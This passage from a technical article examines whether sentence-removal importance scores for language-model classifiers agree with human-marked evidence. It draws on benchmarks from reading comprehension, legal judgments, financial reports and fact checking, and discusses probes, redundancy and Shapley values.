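| Removal scores, Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 62.9 | 56.8 | 72.0 |
| Removal scores, Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| Removal scores, Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 63.9 | 58.8 | 71.5 |
| Removal scores, Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Removal scores, Qwen3.6 27B, prompted | 73.2 | 67.1 | 76.4 |
| Removal scores, Qwen3.6 27B, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 71.2 | 78.7 |
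| Removal scores, Qwen3.5 4B, prompted | 66.3 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Removal scores, Qwen3.5 4B, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 68.8 | 76.2 |
| BM25 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Random order | 9.9 | 22.4 | 50.8 |

The sentence with the highest removal score was one people had marked as evidence in 62.9% to 80.4% of questions, depending on the model. That is six to eight times the rate for a random order and well above the rate for word matching. Cheng and colleagues were testing their own competing method, but removal scores have few settings that they could have tuned badly, and every method ranked the same sentences.

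The top-scoring sentence counts as a hit if it is any one of the marked sentences, and questions have 2.4 marked sentences on average. A hit can therefore leave out some of the evidence. In MultiRC, every question needs at least two sentences, so a user who sees only the top one will never have everything needed to check the answer.

The advantage of removal scores over BM25 word matching shrinks further down the ranking. For the prompted Gemma 4 31B, removal scores lead BM25 by 23.7 points on Hit@1 but by only 1.9 on Recall@5. On AUROC, BM25 is ahead for seven of the eight models. This is probably because many deletions barely change the probability, so the order of those sentences is close to arbitrary. BM25 is worse at finding the best sentence, but it still tends to rank sentences on the right subject above others. Removal scores are therefore better suited to showing one sentence than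 to sorting a whole document by relevance.

Fine-tuning raised Hit@1 for all four language models, by 7.2 to 15.5 points. Some of this gain may come from the models answering more questions correctly. Removal scores measure each sentence's effect on the model's own answer, while the annotators marked support for the correct one, so wrong answers should reduce agreement. On FinQA, the two models that answered fewer than half of the questions correctly had the lowest Hit@1 (57.9% and 61.0%), and the two that answered more than 97% correctly had the highest (90.2% and 90.9%).

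Accuracy cannot account for the whole gain, though, because two models can give nearly the same answers and still respond very differently when a sentence is removed. On Evidence Inference, the prompted Gemma 4 31B answered 91.8% of questions correctly and its fine-tuned version 92.8%, but Hit@1 rose from 38.5% to 69.3%.

Gaps in the marking probably don't explain most of the remaining misses. Perplexity's Locate, a tool trained on marked passages, ranked a marked sentence first for 90.9% of the same questions with the best of seven instructions that Cheng and colleagues tried, so at least that much agreement is possible. Some of Locate's lead may come from having learned which of two equivalent passages annotators tend to mark.

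### Differences between datasets

The range across the eight models is wide on most of the datasets.

| Dataset | Hit@1 of removal scores, lowest to highest | BM25 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 63.7–78.3 | 73.2 | 20.4 |
| SciFact | 59.3–68.6 | 41.0 | 21.8 |
| ContractNLI | 69.9–84.5 | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| HotpotQA | 68.7–86.3 | 20.6 | 5.5 |
| FinQA | 57.9–90.9 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 38.5–78.4 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
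| ConditionalQA | 58.2–82.2 | 41.6 | 5.8 |

Contracts give some of the best results, even though only about two of their roughly 64 sentences are marked and a random choice succeeds 2.4% of the time. Research abstracts are much shorter, and a random choice succeeds about nine times as often, but removal scores never succeed more than 68.6% of the time. Abstracts often report a finding in the results and repeat it in the conclusion, which would weaken the effect of deleting either sentence. With only 206 contract questions, sampling error alone can shift a score by five or six points in either direction, so small differences between models on that dataset could be due to chance.

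On MultiRC, word matching beats removal scores for four of the eight models. The lead is 2.1 points for the fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B, 4.1 for the prompted Gemma 4 31B, and 9.0 and 9.5 for the two smaller prompted models. The leads of 2.1 and 4.1 points could be due to chance, since the dataset has 598 questions, but the other two are too big for that.

The format of MultiRC questions helps explain this, because the text that BM25 matches includes the proposed answer. For example, one question asks how many presents Susan received at her birthday party and proposes "Five". The passage includes "all five friends showed up" and "Each friend had a present for Susan". Both sentences share a distinctive word with the question or its proposed answer, so BM25 can find them without reasoning. The network that Glockner and colleagues trained on this dataset used a similar shortcut. In a trial report,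 however, the name of the treatment may appear throughout, so shared words do little to narrow the search.

BM25 never runs the classifier, so it selects the same sentences for every model. Its 73.2% score on MultiRC therefore doesn't measure what any model relied on, and a removal score near that level is by itself weak evidence of faithfulness. Hit@1 is more informative on contracts or comparison questions, where word matching mostly fails.

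Cheng and colleagues reran two models on the three datasets with the longest documents, this time without merging sentences to stay under the limit of 64, so some documents had more than a thousand sentences. Hit@1 for removal scores fell only mildly as the number of sentences grew, while Recall@5 fell more.

### An earlier test on Chinese reading questions

He et al. (2022) indirectly tested sentence deletion against human-marked evidence, using a three-step procedure. They used C3, a set of multiple-choice questions about Chinese texts, and had marked evidence only for the validation questions.

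1. They trained a classifier on the questions and their correct answers.
2. For each training question, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the sentence whose deletion most changed the output for the correct answer, in either direction.
3. They treated these sentences as if people had marked them, and trained another model to choose an answer and extract one evidence sentence together.

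For comparison, they trained the same kind of extractor on sentences chosen by word-vector similarity to the question and its correct answer. They then scored both extractors against the human-marked evidence. The F1 score for evidence rose from 65.5 with word vectors to 68.8 with deletion. With a larger model, it rose from 68.0 to 76.4. The share of correct answers also rose, from 71.9% to 72.5% with the smaller model and from 76.8% to 78.8% with the larger one.

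For example, the two ways of choosing sentences gave different results on a question about what the relationship between two speakers might be. Word vectors selected the woman's remark that they had not seen each other for more than ten years, while deletion selected the man's reply that she hadn't changed since college, which suggests that they were fellow students.

These scores are for the trained extractor rather than the deletion method that supplied its training examples. The two can differ considerably, because a model trained on many imperfect examples can learn the general pattern and ignore some of the errors. This happened in the Jevidence study, where a small model trained only on removal scores averaged 85.4% on Hit@1, while the removal scores themselves averaged about 72%. The sentences He and colleagues selected by deletion may therefore have scored below 68.8 and 76.4 against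 the human marks.

The setup was also favourable in other ways. The deletion step used the correct answers, which a system in use would not have. He and colleagues tried different weights for evidence in training and reported the best results on the validation questions, with no separate test set for evidence. Since they did the same for the word-vector extractor, this tuning affects the absolute scores more than the comparison. The results support the claim that deletion finds better training examples than word similarity, at least on these questions.

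### Court judgments and legal experts

Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, compared text selected by a related method with text marked by lawyers. They collected about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases, deleted the closing passages that state the decision, and trained models to predict whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Five legal experts independently read 56 of the cases, predicted each outcome and marked the sentences that explained their prediction. The experts predicted 94% of the outcomes correctly on average, while the best model predicted 78% correctly on a larger test set.

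The model could not read a whole case at once, so it worked in two stages. One network read overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and summarized each as a list of numbers, and another combined the summaries into a prediction. Malik and colleagues therefore removed text at both levels:

1. They masked one chunk's summary at a time and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted outcome.
2. They kept the chunks with positive scores, meaning those whose loss made the prediction less likely.
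3. Within each of these chunks, they masked one sentence at a time and measured the change in the first network's output.
4. They divided each change by the length of the sentence and selected roughly the top 40% of sentences in the chunk.

Chunk scores are calculated like removal scores, but by masking a chunk instead of deleting a sentence. Sentence scores differ more because they use the output of the network that read the chunk, not the final prediction. They are also divided by length, which favours short sentences.

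Malik and colleagues then measured the overlap between the selected text and each expert's marks. Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared text by all the text that either the method or the expert selected, was between 0.32 and 0.33 for all five experts. A second measure, which divides the shared text by the shorter of the two selections, ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. The second measure can be much higher when the selections differ in length. For example, if a method selected 100 sentences and an expert marked only 20, all of them among those 100, the second measure would be 1 and the Jaccard similarity would be 0.2.

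Malik and colleagues concluded that a machine's explanation of a judgment differs widely from a legal expert's. The size of that gap is hard to judge from the scores alone, because experts also differ from one another. Three of the five experts tended to mark both the substantive and the procedural grounds for a decision, while the other two often marked only the minimum needed to reach it. On the forgiving measure, the closest pair of experts scored 0.91, not far above the method's best result of 0.83.

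Some overlap would also occur by chance, because the method and the experts both select so much text. Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, report that the average expert explanation is 1,586 words long and the average case 3,716, so the experts marked about 43% of the text. A random 40% of a case would overlap with such an explanation on about 17% of the case's text, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.26. If the method skipped half of the chunks and so selected only 20%, the chance level would be about 0.16. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a similarity of 0.33 is moderately better than chance.

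Prasad and colleagues refined the method by passing each chunk's score down to its sentences, so that sentences in important chunks rank higher. They compared the results with the text the experts had ranked as most important. Average Jaccard similarity across the five experts rose from 0.31 to 0.33, though it fell slightly for one of them.

Prasad and colleagues also applied the refined method to a second model, which predicted outcomes more accurately than the first. The sentences selected for this model agreed less with every expert's choices. They suggest that the second model, which they had trained on whole cases and not just the final parts, used sentences that help prediction but do not appear in the experts' explanations. If so, agreement could be low even though the method correctly identified the sentences the model used. Researchers still test on the same 56 cases, for example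 in *Vichara* (2026), which presents a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeal decisions.

### Benchmarks without a removal baseline

ERASER compares several ways of scoring the words in a text but does not test sentence removal. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020), which covers film reviews and propaganda in news articles, does not test it either. These benchmarks therefore provide no score for removal to compare with the 2026 results.

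The film-review results show how much the scores depend on the length of the marked passages. Annotators marked words and phrases in the reviews, and Pruthi and colleagues scored every method word by word. Three methods that select whole sentences had F1 scores between 12.3 and 18.1. Selecting the words that received the most attention inside a BERT classifier scored 27.7, without any training on marked evidence. Pruthi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the mismatch between whole sentences and marked phrases. Sentence removal would have the same problem, since selecting a 40-word sentence to capture a three-word phrase adds 37 words that count as errors.

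## What does agreement with human evidence show about the model?

Removal scores often pick out the sentences that people marked, but this agreement is a sign of faithfulness only if the model depends on roughly the same sentences as people do. Developers often compute the scores to find out whether it does, so they can't assume it when they judge the scores. Explanations that language models write have the same problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that writes a plausible rationale should be credited with generating rationales, not with explaining its decision.

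### When the scores and the people disagree

If annotators did not mark the top-scoring sentence, the scores may misrepresent what the model relied on. But the annotators may have marked only one of several good passages, or the model may have relied on something no annotator would think of.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can choose answers on grounds a person would not use. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the RACE exam questions, and it answered 65.7% of them correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, leaving only the passage and the four options, the classifier kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. In most of those cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Human annotators mark the text that answers the question as evidence, so accurate importance scores for this classifier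 could easily rank other sentences first. Ju and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with human evidence cannot prove an importance score wrong.

In one set of court cases, researchers could trace part of a mismatch to the model. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict from the facts of a case whether the court found a violation. More than a third of the training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court never examined the complaint itself, but the dataset labels them "no violation". Nearly all of these cases open with a stock sentence about the applicant's nationality and legal representation, and their paragraph numbers are lower. The classifier learned these cues. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered its macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) from 81 to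 51, and inserting the word "represented" into a case with a violation could flip the prediction.

The researchers then had a legal expert pick out irrelevant cues and trained new classifiers that were penalised for encoding them. To measure agreement, they selected as many top-scoring paragraphs as the expert had marked and counted how many were the same. This share rose from 29.7% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for a random choice, while accuracy hardly changed. On three related tasks, the share rose by four to six points. The importance scores came from integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internal derivatives instead of deleting text. The same method was used before and after the model changed, so part of the original mismatch was probably due to the model relying on the wrong things, which the scores accurately reflected. Most of the mismatch remained, however, and the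 experiment can't show whether the model or the scores caused it.

### Matches without dependence

A match can also be misleading. The deposit classifier might be given a document with a sentence that mentions both the Northfield court and the missed deadline. A lawyer would mark this sentence because of the deadline, while its removal score would be the highest because of the court's name, and the test would still record a hit. Word matching with BM25 scored hits on most MultiRC questions without running any model.

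Agreement with human evidence was a poor guide to faithfulness in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which compared the two on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people marked the important words. The study measured faithfulness by how often the words an explanation selected preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. For each of three language models, tested on about 400 examples, the correlation between this measure and overlap with the human marks was between −0.04 and 0.04.

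This is weaker evidence than it looks. The samples were big enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so a smaller one could have been missed. The explanations also scored single words, not sentences. The faithfulness measure changed considerably depending on how the other words were removed, and an unreliable measure makes any correlation look closer to zero. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which found that human-marked text does not necessarily do well on automatic tests of necessity and sufficiency.

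### The case for taking agreement seriously

Unlike word matching, removal scores depend only on the model's probabilities, so information about which sentences people would mark can reach them only through the model. Ju and colleagues concede that, because erasure methods use no human annotation, a similarity to human explanations can be seen as coming from the model's own reasoning.

On the contracts in the Jevidence benchmark, humans marked the sentence with the highest removal score as evidence about thirty times as often as a randomly chosen sentence. This would be very unlikely if the models' answers were unrelated to the marked clauses.

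A high score shows that deleting the sentence changed the output, and agreement with human evidence suggests why. The side effects of deletion, such as a shorter text, can occur with any sentence, marked or not. Because they don't obviously favor marked sentences, they can't easily explain such a high hit rate. More likely, the models usually reacted to what the marked sentences said.

Marked sentences tend to share words with the question, so a model might react to losing those words without using the sentence's meaning. This can't fully explain the agreement on contracts, where word matching finds marked sentences far less often than removal scores do, but it could explain most of the agreement on MultiRC.

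The argument also applies to a model's behaviour over many documents. It makes any one high score somewhat more credible, but we can learn little from it about the questions where the top sentence was unmarked, and nothing about whether the unselected sentences mattered. It is strongest when separate evidence shows that the model uses the document, such as a change in its answer when all the marked sentences are deleted together.

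### Swiss court judgments

Annotators usually mark only the text that supports an answer. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) also collected text that counts against it, which makes it possible to test the sign of a removal score. They used 108 Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases, split equally among German, French and Italian. Two law students and a lawyer read each full judgment and marked the parts of the facts section that supported or opposed the outcome. Everything else counted as neutral. The annotators could mark parts of sentences, because a single sentence may contain facts that point in opposite directions.

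The models had to predict from the facts alone whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. For the 74 cases in the test set, Santosh and colleagues deleted between one and four marked passages with the same label and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They labelled the deleted text "supports" if confidence fell, "opposes" if it rose, and "neutral" if it did not change, then compared these labels with the experts'.

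The table gives F1 scores for predicting the outcome (averaged over the two outcomes) and for identifying supporting passages. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, is the score a rule would get by randomly labeling half of all deletions "supports".

| Model | Outcome: German | French | Italian | "Supports": German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per language | 69.1 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 40.2 | 11.2 |
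| Multilingual model, trained on each language separately | 67.9 | 69.2 | 65.3 | 17.5 | 42.8 | 13.5 |
| Multilingual model, trained on all three together | 68.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 27.0 | 48.5 | 18.8 |
| The same, with machine-translated cases added | 70.6 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Random labels | – | – | – | 16.5 | 43.8 | 4.1 |

Models that predicted better did not reliably agree better with the human evidence. Replacing the single-language models with a multilingual one worsened predictions in all three languages but slightly improved agreement. Adding translated cases to the jointly trained model improved its predictions in all three languages, but its agreement fell in German and French.

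F1 was lower still for the other two labels, between 3.6 and 19.1 for neutral passages and never above 3.8 for opposing ones. Santosh and colleagues take the low F1 as a sign that the models draw flawed inferences about which facts matter, but the scoring rule would produce low F1 even for a good model with accurate removal scores.

The main problem is that the rule rarely returns "neutral", although about 85% of the deletions have that label. A model's confidence nearly always changes slightly when text is deleted, and the rule counts even a fall from 0.812 to 0.811 as support. The best neutral score, 19.1, implies that the rule recognised only about one neutral deletion in ten. It classified the rest as supporting or opposing, and they far outnumber the deletions that belong in those classes.

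If the scores had the right sign for every supporting and opposing passage, and the tiny changes for neutral passages were positive half the time, F1 for "supports" in German would be only about 31. The best model's 27.0 is fairly close to this ceiling, though low on a scale from 0 to 100. In French, the ceiling would be about 72, but the models did little better than random labels. Calling every French deletion "supports" would have scored 56, higher than any of the models.

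The expert labels and the scores can also refer to different outcomes, because the experts marked what supported the court's decision, while the scores measure support for the model's prediction. If the court dismissed an appeal and the model predicts approval, a sentence that favours dismissal should have a negative score. The test counts that score as an error, even though it is accurate.

Only 959 of the roughly 28,000 deletions remove a single passage, as ordinary removal scores do. The rest remove groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of passages. A case with nine neutral passages has 36 pairs and 126 groups of four. Cases with many passages therefore dominate the results, and the thousands of overlapping deletions from 74 cases provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute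 scores, since the same rule was used to score every model, but differences of two or three points could easily be noise. Santosh and colleagues call for a measure that accounts for the size of each change. Treating small changes as neutral would be a simple improvement.

### Swapping the name of the lower court

The same study includes a test that doesn't rely on what experts consider relevant. The annotators had also marked where the facts mention the lower court that had heard the case. Santosh and colleagues replaced the court's name with the names of other courts, left the rest of the text unchanged, and reran the models. The name takes up about seven tokens in a text of 350.

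On average, the swaps moved the models' confidence by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the direction. Up to 4.9% of swaps flipped a prediction from approval to dismissal, and up to 4.8% from dismissal to approval. The Northfield problem therefore occurs in real models. A court's name may hint at the area of law, so the models' reliance on it may not be pure prejudice, but the experts did not mark it as a reason for the outcome.

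An accurate removal score would give some credit to the sentence that names the court, which would lower its agreement with the experts. The swaps therefore confirm that some of the disagreement comes from the models, but the average effect is too small to show that most of it does.

### Taking evidence away from fact-checkers

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted text and then asked people whether it was needed, rather than comparing scores with marks people had made in advance. They trained three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to check claims against evidence from Wikipedia. For claims that all three models judged correctly, they deleted a sentence or phrase from the evidence. They then showed people 1,000 examples in which all three models switched to "not enough information", 1,000 in which none did, and 1,000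 in which the models disagreed. For claims from HoVer, a dataset with only two labels, the switch was to "not supported" instead.

| Reaction of the three models | People found the rest insufficient: sentence deleted | Phrase deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All switched | 373 of 400 | 599 of 600 |
| They disagreed | 329 of 400 | 494 of 600 |
| None switched | 275 of 400 | 155 of 600 |

When all three models reacted, people nearly always agreed that something important was missing. For phrases, this is strong evidence that the models detect the omissions that people would notice. For sentences, the evidence is weaker, because people considered the deleted sentence necessary in 93% of these cases, only modestly more than the 81% across all examples. All the deleted text came from passages that annotators had chosen as evidence, so the experiment can't show how the models would react to the loss of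 irrelevant sentences.

The lack of a reaction was much less informative. In 275 of the 400 cases where no model reacted to a missing sentence, people thought the remaining evidence was insufficient. In 93 they considered the deleted sentence irrelevant, and in the other 32 they said the remaining text repeated it. Judging by these responses, redundancy explains few of the cases.

Part of the explanation is that the models sometimes didn't need evidence. Given only a claim from HoVer, BERT still gave a verdict on 36% of the examples, RoBERTa on 23% and ALBERT on 14%. The figure was below 4% on the other two datasets, so the results there must have another explanation. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models rely on words that the claim and the evidence share. In one example, BERT judged that Atlantic Records originally released an album, based on a sentence that gave only the release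 date.

For removal scores, this suggests that high scores are better evidence than low ones. People usually also consider high-scoring text necessary, but a low score on text they consider necessary may accurately show that the model would have given the same answer without it. The comparison isn't exact, because Atanasova and colleagues recorded only whether the label changed, and a removal score can be large even when the label stays the same. The models they tested are also old and small, so removing text may change the label more often in current ones.

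### A probe that agrees better than its own training data

Jevidence learns to predict removal scores, yet it matches human evidence better than those scores do (85.4% against about 72% on Hit@1). Agreement with human evidence is therefore not a measure of faithfulness, since it would rank a prediction of the scores as more faithful than the scores themselves.

Jevidence is a linear probe, which means that it adds up numbers from inside the model with a fixed weight for each. The numbers come from the model's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. For sentence $i$ and head $h$, let $a_{i,h}$ be the total attention that the last token of the input pays to the sentence, and let $\bar{a}_{i,h}$ be the average attention from the few tokens just before the last one. With $H$ heads, the probe's score is

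$$s_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\theta_h \, a_{i,h} + \theta_{H+h} \, \bar{a}_{i,h}\right).$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the correlation between the scores $s_i$ and the removal scores $d_i$ within each question. Cheng and colleagues used 44,747 questions and no marked evidence.

Averaging is part of the explanation. The probe has between 256 and 768 weights and must use the same ones for all 379,405 training sentences, so it can't reproduce quirks of individual removal scores, such as a change caused by an awkward gap in the text. It can only learn which heads tend to attend to sentences that matter. Attention can also fall on two sentences with the same content, even though deleting just one of them may not change the model's output.

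Averaging isn't enough, though. When the probe used only the attention from the last token, its top sentence was marked 63.1% of the time, less often than with the removal scores themselves. Using the tokens just before the last one instead raised this to 83.5%, so most of the gain came from changing which tokens' attention the probe used. On three of the four Gemma models, adding up the attention from the last four tokens, with no training, also beat removal scores, by 11 to 19 points. On the Qwen models the same sum mostly failed, with its top sentence marked 12.6% to 45.3% of the time.

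These results suggest that some heads attend to text that is relevant to the question, and that training helps the probe find those heads. But text can be relevant and receive attention without affecting the answer. Agreement with human evidence can also vary widely while the model stays the same. On FinQA, averaging over seven earlier tokens instead of eight raised the probe's Hit@1 for the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B from 69.3% to 93.5%, although every decision was identical.

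To find out where the probe does better, Cheng and colleagues reran two versions of Gemma 4 31B, once without any of the marked sentences and once with only those sentences. On questions where deleting a single marked sentence lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05, the probe led removal scores by only 1.2 points for the fine-tuned version and 4.6 for the prompted one. These gaps are small partly because of how the questions were grouped, since a question belongs to this group only if one of its marked sentences has a fairly high removal score.

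In the remaining questions, the probe led by 20 to 30 points for the fine-tuned version and by 34 to 42 for the prompted one. Removal scores do fail on some of these questions. If the answer changes only when all the marked sentences are removed together, the model depends on them, but single-deletion scores miss this. In other questions, the model seems to give the same answer with or without the document. There may then be no dependence for any method to find, so low removal scores would be correct. Hit@1 credits the probe equally in both cases. Cheng and colleagues write that the probe "faithfully recovers marked evidence", but this describes agreement with human marks, not faithfulness to the model.

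### Wrong decisions

The evidence people mark supports the correct answer, so there is no clear reason for a faithful explanation of a wrong answer to match it. If the museum classifier wrongly returned "not supported" because it gave too much weight to the exhibition fee, the sentence about the fee would rank first. Deleting the sentence about visitors under 16 would make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer, so that sentence would have a negative score. This ranking would explain the error correctly, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

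Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods separately on right and wrong decisions, and the probe matched marked evidence more often in both cases. When the models were wrong, the probe's agreement fell only a little for some, such as the prompted Gemma 4 12B (from 89.9% to 85.1%), but more for others, such as the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B (from 86.1% to 68.9%). Cheng and colleagues see an advantage in the probe's ability to find evidence for the right answer even when the model gets it wrong. That evidence helps a user check the decision, but it may mislead a developer who wants to know what caused the mistake.

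Low agreement with human evidence on wrong decisions doesn't prove that removal scores are accurate for those decisions. A model can find the right row of a financial table and then misread it. A faithful score should still select the row that people marked as evidence. Deleting the top-scoring sentence and checking whether the mistake goes away would be a better test than comparing that sentence with the human evidence.

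### Changing the proposed answer

Cheng and colleagues built FinQA-CF from 550 questions about financial reports. The model has to decide whether a proposed value is correct. Each question has three versions, all with the same document and marked evidence. The first version proposes the correct value. The second proposes a wrong value, calculated with a neighbouring number such as the figure for a different year. The third proposes the letter "x" as the value.

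The probe's agreement with the marked evidence barely changed between versions. Removal scores agreed much less often when the value was wrong or a placeholder, with drops of 60% or more in some cases. Agreement also fell for other methods based on deleting text. Cheng and colleagues describe the probe's stability as robustness, which is fair when the goal is to find relevant text.

The drop may be what faithful scores should show. Suppose a report gives sales of $100 million in 2024 and $115 million in 2025, and the question is how much sales grew. The table uses invented probabilities to show how a sensible model might respond.

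| Proposed growth | Model's answer | Probability with the full report | Without the 2025 figure | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Correct | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 25% | Not correct | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| x | Not correct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The model needs the 2025 figure to confirm that 15% is correct. Without that figure, it still can't confirm 25%, so it still labels that answer "not correct". It can reject "x" without reading the report. The line containing the figure therefore matters a lot to the first decision and very little to the other two, even though its human mark is the same for all three. Ju and colleagues caution more generally that when similar inputs produce different importance scores, the model's reasoning may really have changed.

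With the letter "x", a low removal score is probably accurate. The score is harder to interpret with the wrong value, because the model may reject 25% either because it found no support for it or because it calculated the real growth from the two figures and found that it differed. Deleting the 2025 figure leaves the answer unchanged in both cases, so the removal score is the same, even though the model used the figure only in the second case. Changing the figure from $115 million to $125 million would distinguish the two cases, because a model that does the calculation would switch its answer to "correct".

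## What happens when sentences repeat each other or work only together?

A removal score measures the effect of deleting one sentence while all the others stay in place, so it depends on what the others contain. In the museum example, the classifier judges the claim that children can enter free of charge. Suppose it gives "supported" a probability of 0.5 when sentences A and B are both missing, and 0.9 when both are present. A and B might repeat each other, like "Visitors under 16 do not pay for entry" and "Admission is free for children". Or the claim might follow only from the two together, as with "Holders of a junior card enter free" and "Every child receives a junior card at the door".

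| | A and B repeat each other | A and B work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With only A, or only B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal score of each | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Sum of the two removal scores | 0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of deleting both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the two sentences repeat each other, both score 0, just like the sentence about the building's age, even though the classifier's answer depends only on them. If they work only together, each scores 0.4, and the scores add up to 0.8, twice the effect of deleting both. Each 0.4 correctly measures the effect of deleting one sentence, but it is not that sentence's share of the decision.

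Let $v(S)$ be the probability when only the sentences in $S$ are present out of this pair. The removal scores are $d_A = v(AB) - v(B)$ and $d_B = v(AB) - v(A)$, so

$$d_A + d_B - \big[v(AB) - v(\varnothing)\big] = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing).$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between the two sentences. It is −0.4 when the sentences repeat each other, +0.4 when they work only together, and 0 when they contribute independently. Measuring it for one pair takes one extra run, with both sentences deleted, but a document of 36 sentences has 630 pairs. Also, if three sentences repeat the same fact, deleting any two of them still changes nothing.

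Lawyers know this problem from the "but for" test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire passes the test.

Sentences can seem to repeat each other only because their scores are measured in probability. Suppose two sentences make separate points and each adds 2.2 to the log-odds of "supported". Starting from 0.5, one sentence raises the probability to 0.9 and both raise it to about 0.99. Removing either one then lowers the probability by only about 0.09, although removing both lowers it by about 0.49. On the log-odds scale, each sentence scores 2.2 and removing both gives exactly 4.4. When a classifier is confident, sentences that repeat nothing can therefore get low removal scores in probability. Switching to log-odds doesn't help when sentences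 truly repeat each other, because each one scores 0 on either scale.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the sentences. Start with none of the sentences, add them one at a time in a random order, and note how much the probability rises when sentence $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

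$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $m$ sentences. With two sentences there are only two orders. If they repeat each other, A adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.2. If they work only together, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, which also averages 0.2. The same goes for B.

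The repeated sentences no longer score 0, and in both cases the values add up to the total effect of 0.4. But both cases now give scores of 0.2 and 0.2, so a reader can't tell whether deleting one sentence would change nothing or remove the whole effect. No deletion in either case changes the probability by 0.2.

A sentence's Shapley value also shrinks as more sentences repeat the same fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three AI agents that all return the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leaving out one agent does not lower the score, so the leave-one-out method gives each agent 0, while the Shapley method gives each 14/3. If ten sentences in the museum document stated that children enter free, each would get a Shapley value of 0.04 and could rank below a remark with a small effect of its own.

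*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that repeated text can get too much credit because it can be deleted in several places. Its proposed method shifts credit from the copies to text that adds something unique. This separates the contributions more cleanly, but it could rank the decisive fact lower because the document states it twice.

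Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every subset of sentences, which is about 69 billion runs for 36 sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that the exact computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

### How often documents repeat the evidence

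*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated facts in two benchmarks of questions about documents with text, tables and charts. A language model annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of the 420. In the main sample of long documents, 19.5% of questions relied on a fact that the document also stated in full outside the passages marked as evidence. The reviewers' corrections suggest that the true share is nearer 30%. Repetition was most common in financial reports (54%, or 14 of 26 questions) and rare in tutorial slides (4%).

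They then tested how this affects masking. They gave four models six pages of a document at a time and covered either the marked passage alone or every passage they had found that stated the fact. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Fact repeated: marked passage covered | Fact repeated: all copies covered | Fact stated once: marked passage covered |
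|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the marked passage was covered but not when all the copies were. In these cases the model depended on the fact, but covering one passage didn't reveal it. Each figure for repeated facts is based on only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers chose questions whose facts they could locate precisely, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. The effect is still too large to be explained by the masking itself, since covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers.

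Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: whether the answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact that passage states, and which passage the model used. Covering one passage tests the first, and covering all the copies tests the second. No combination of deletions shows which of two copies the model used. A low removal score for a repeated sentence therefore correctly shows that the sentence was unnecessary, but it does not show whether the model used it.

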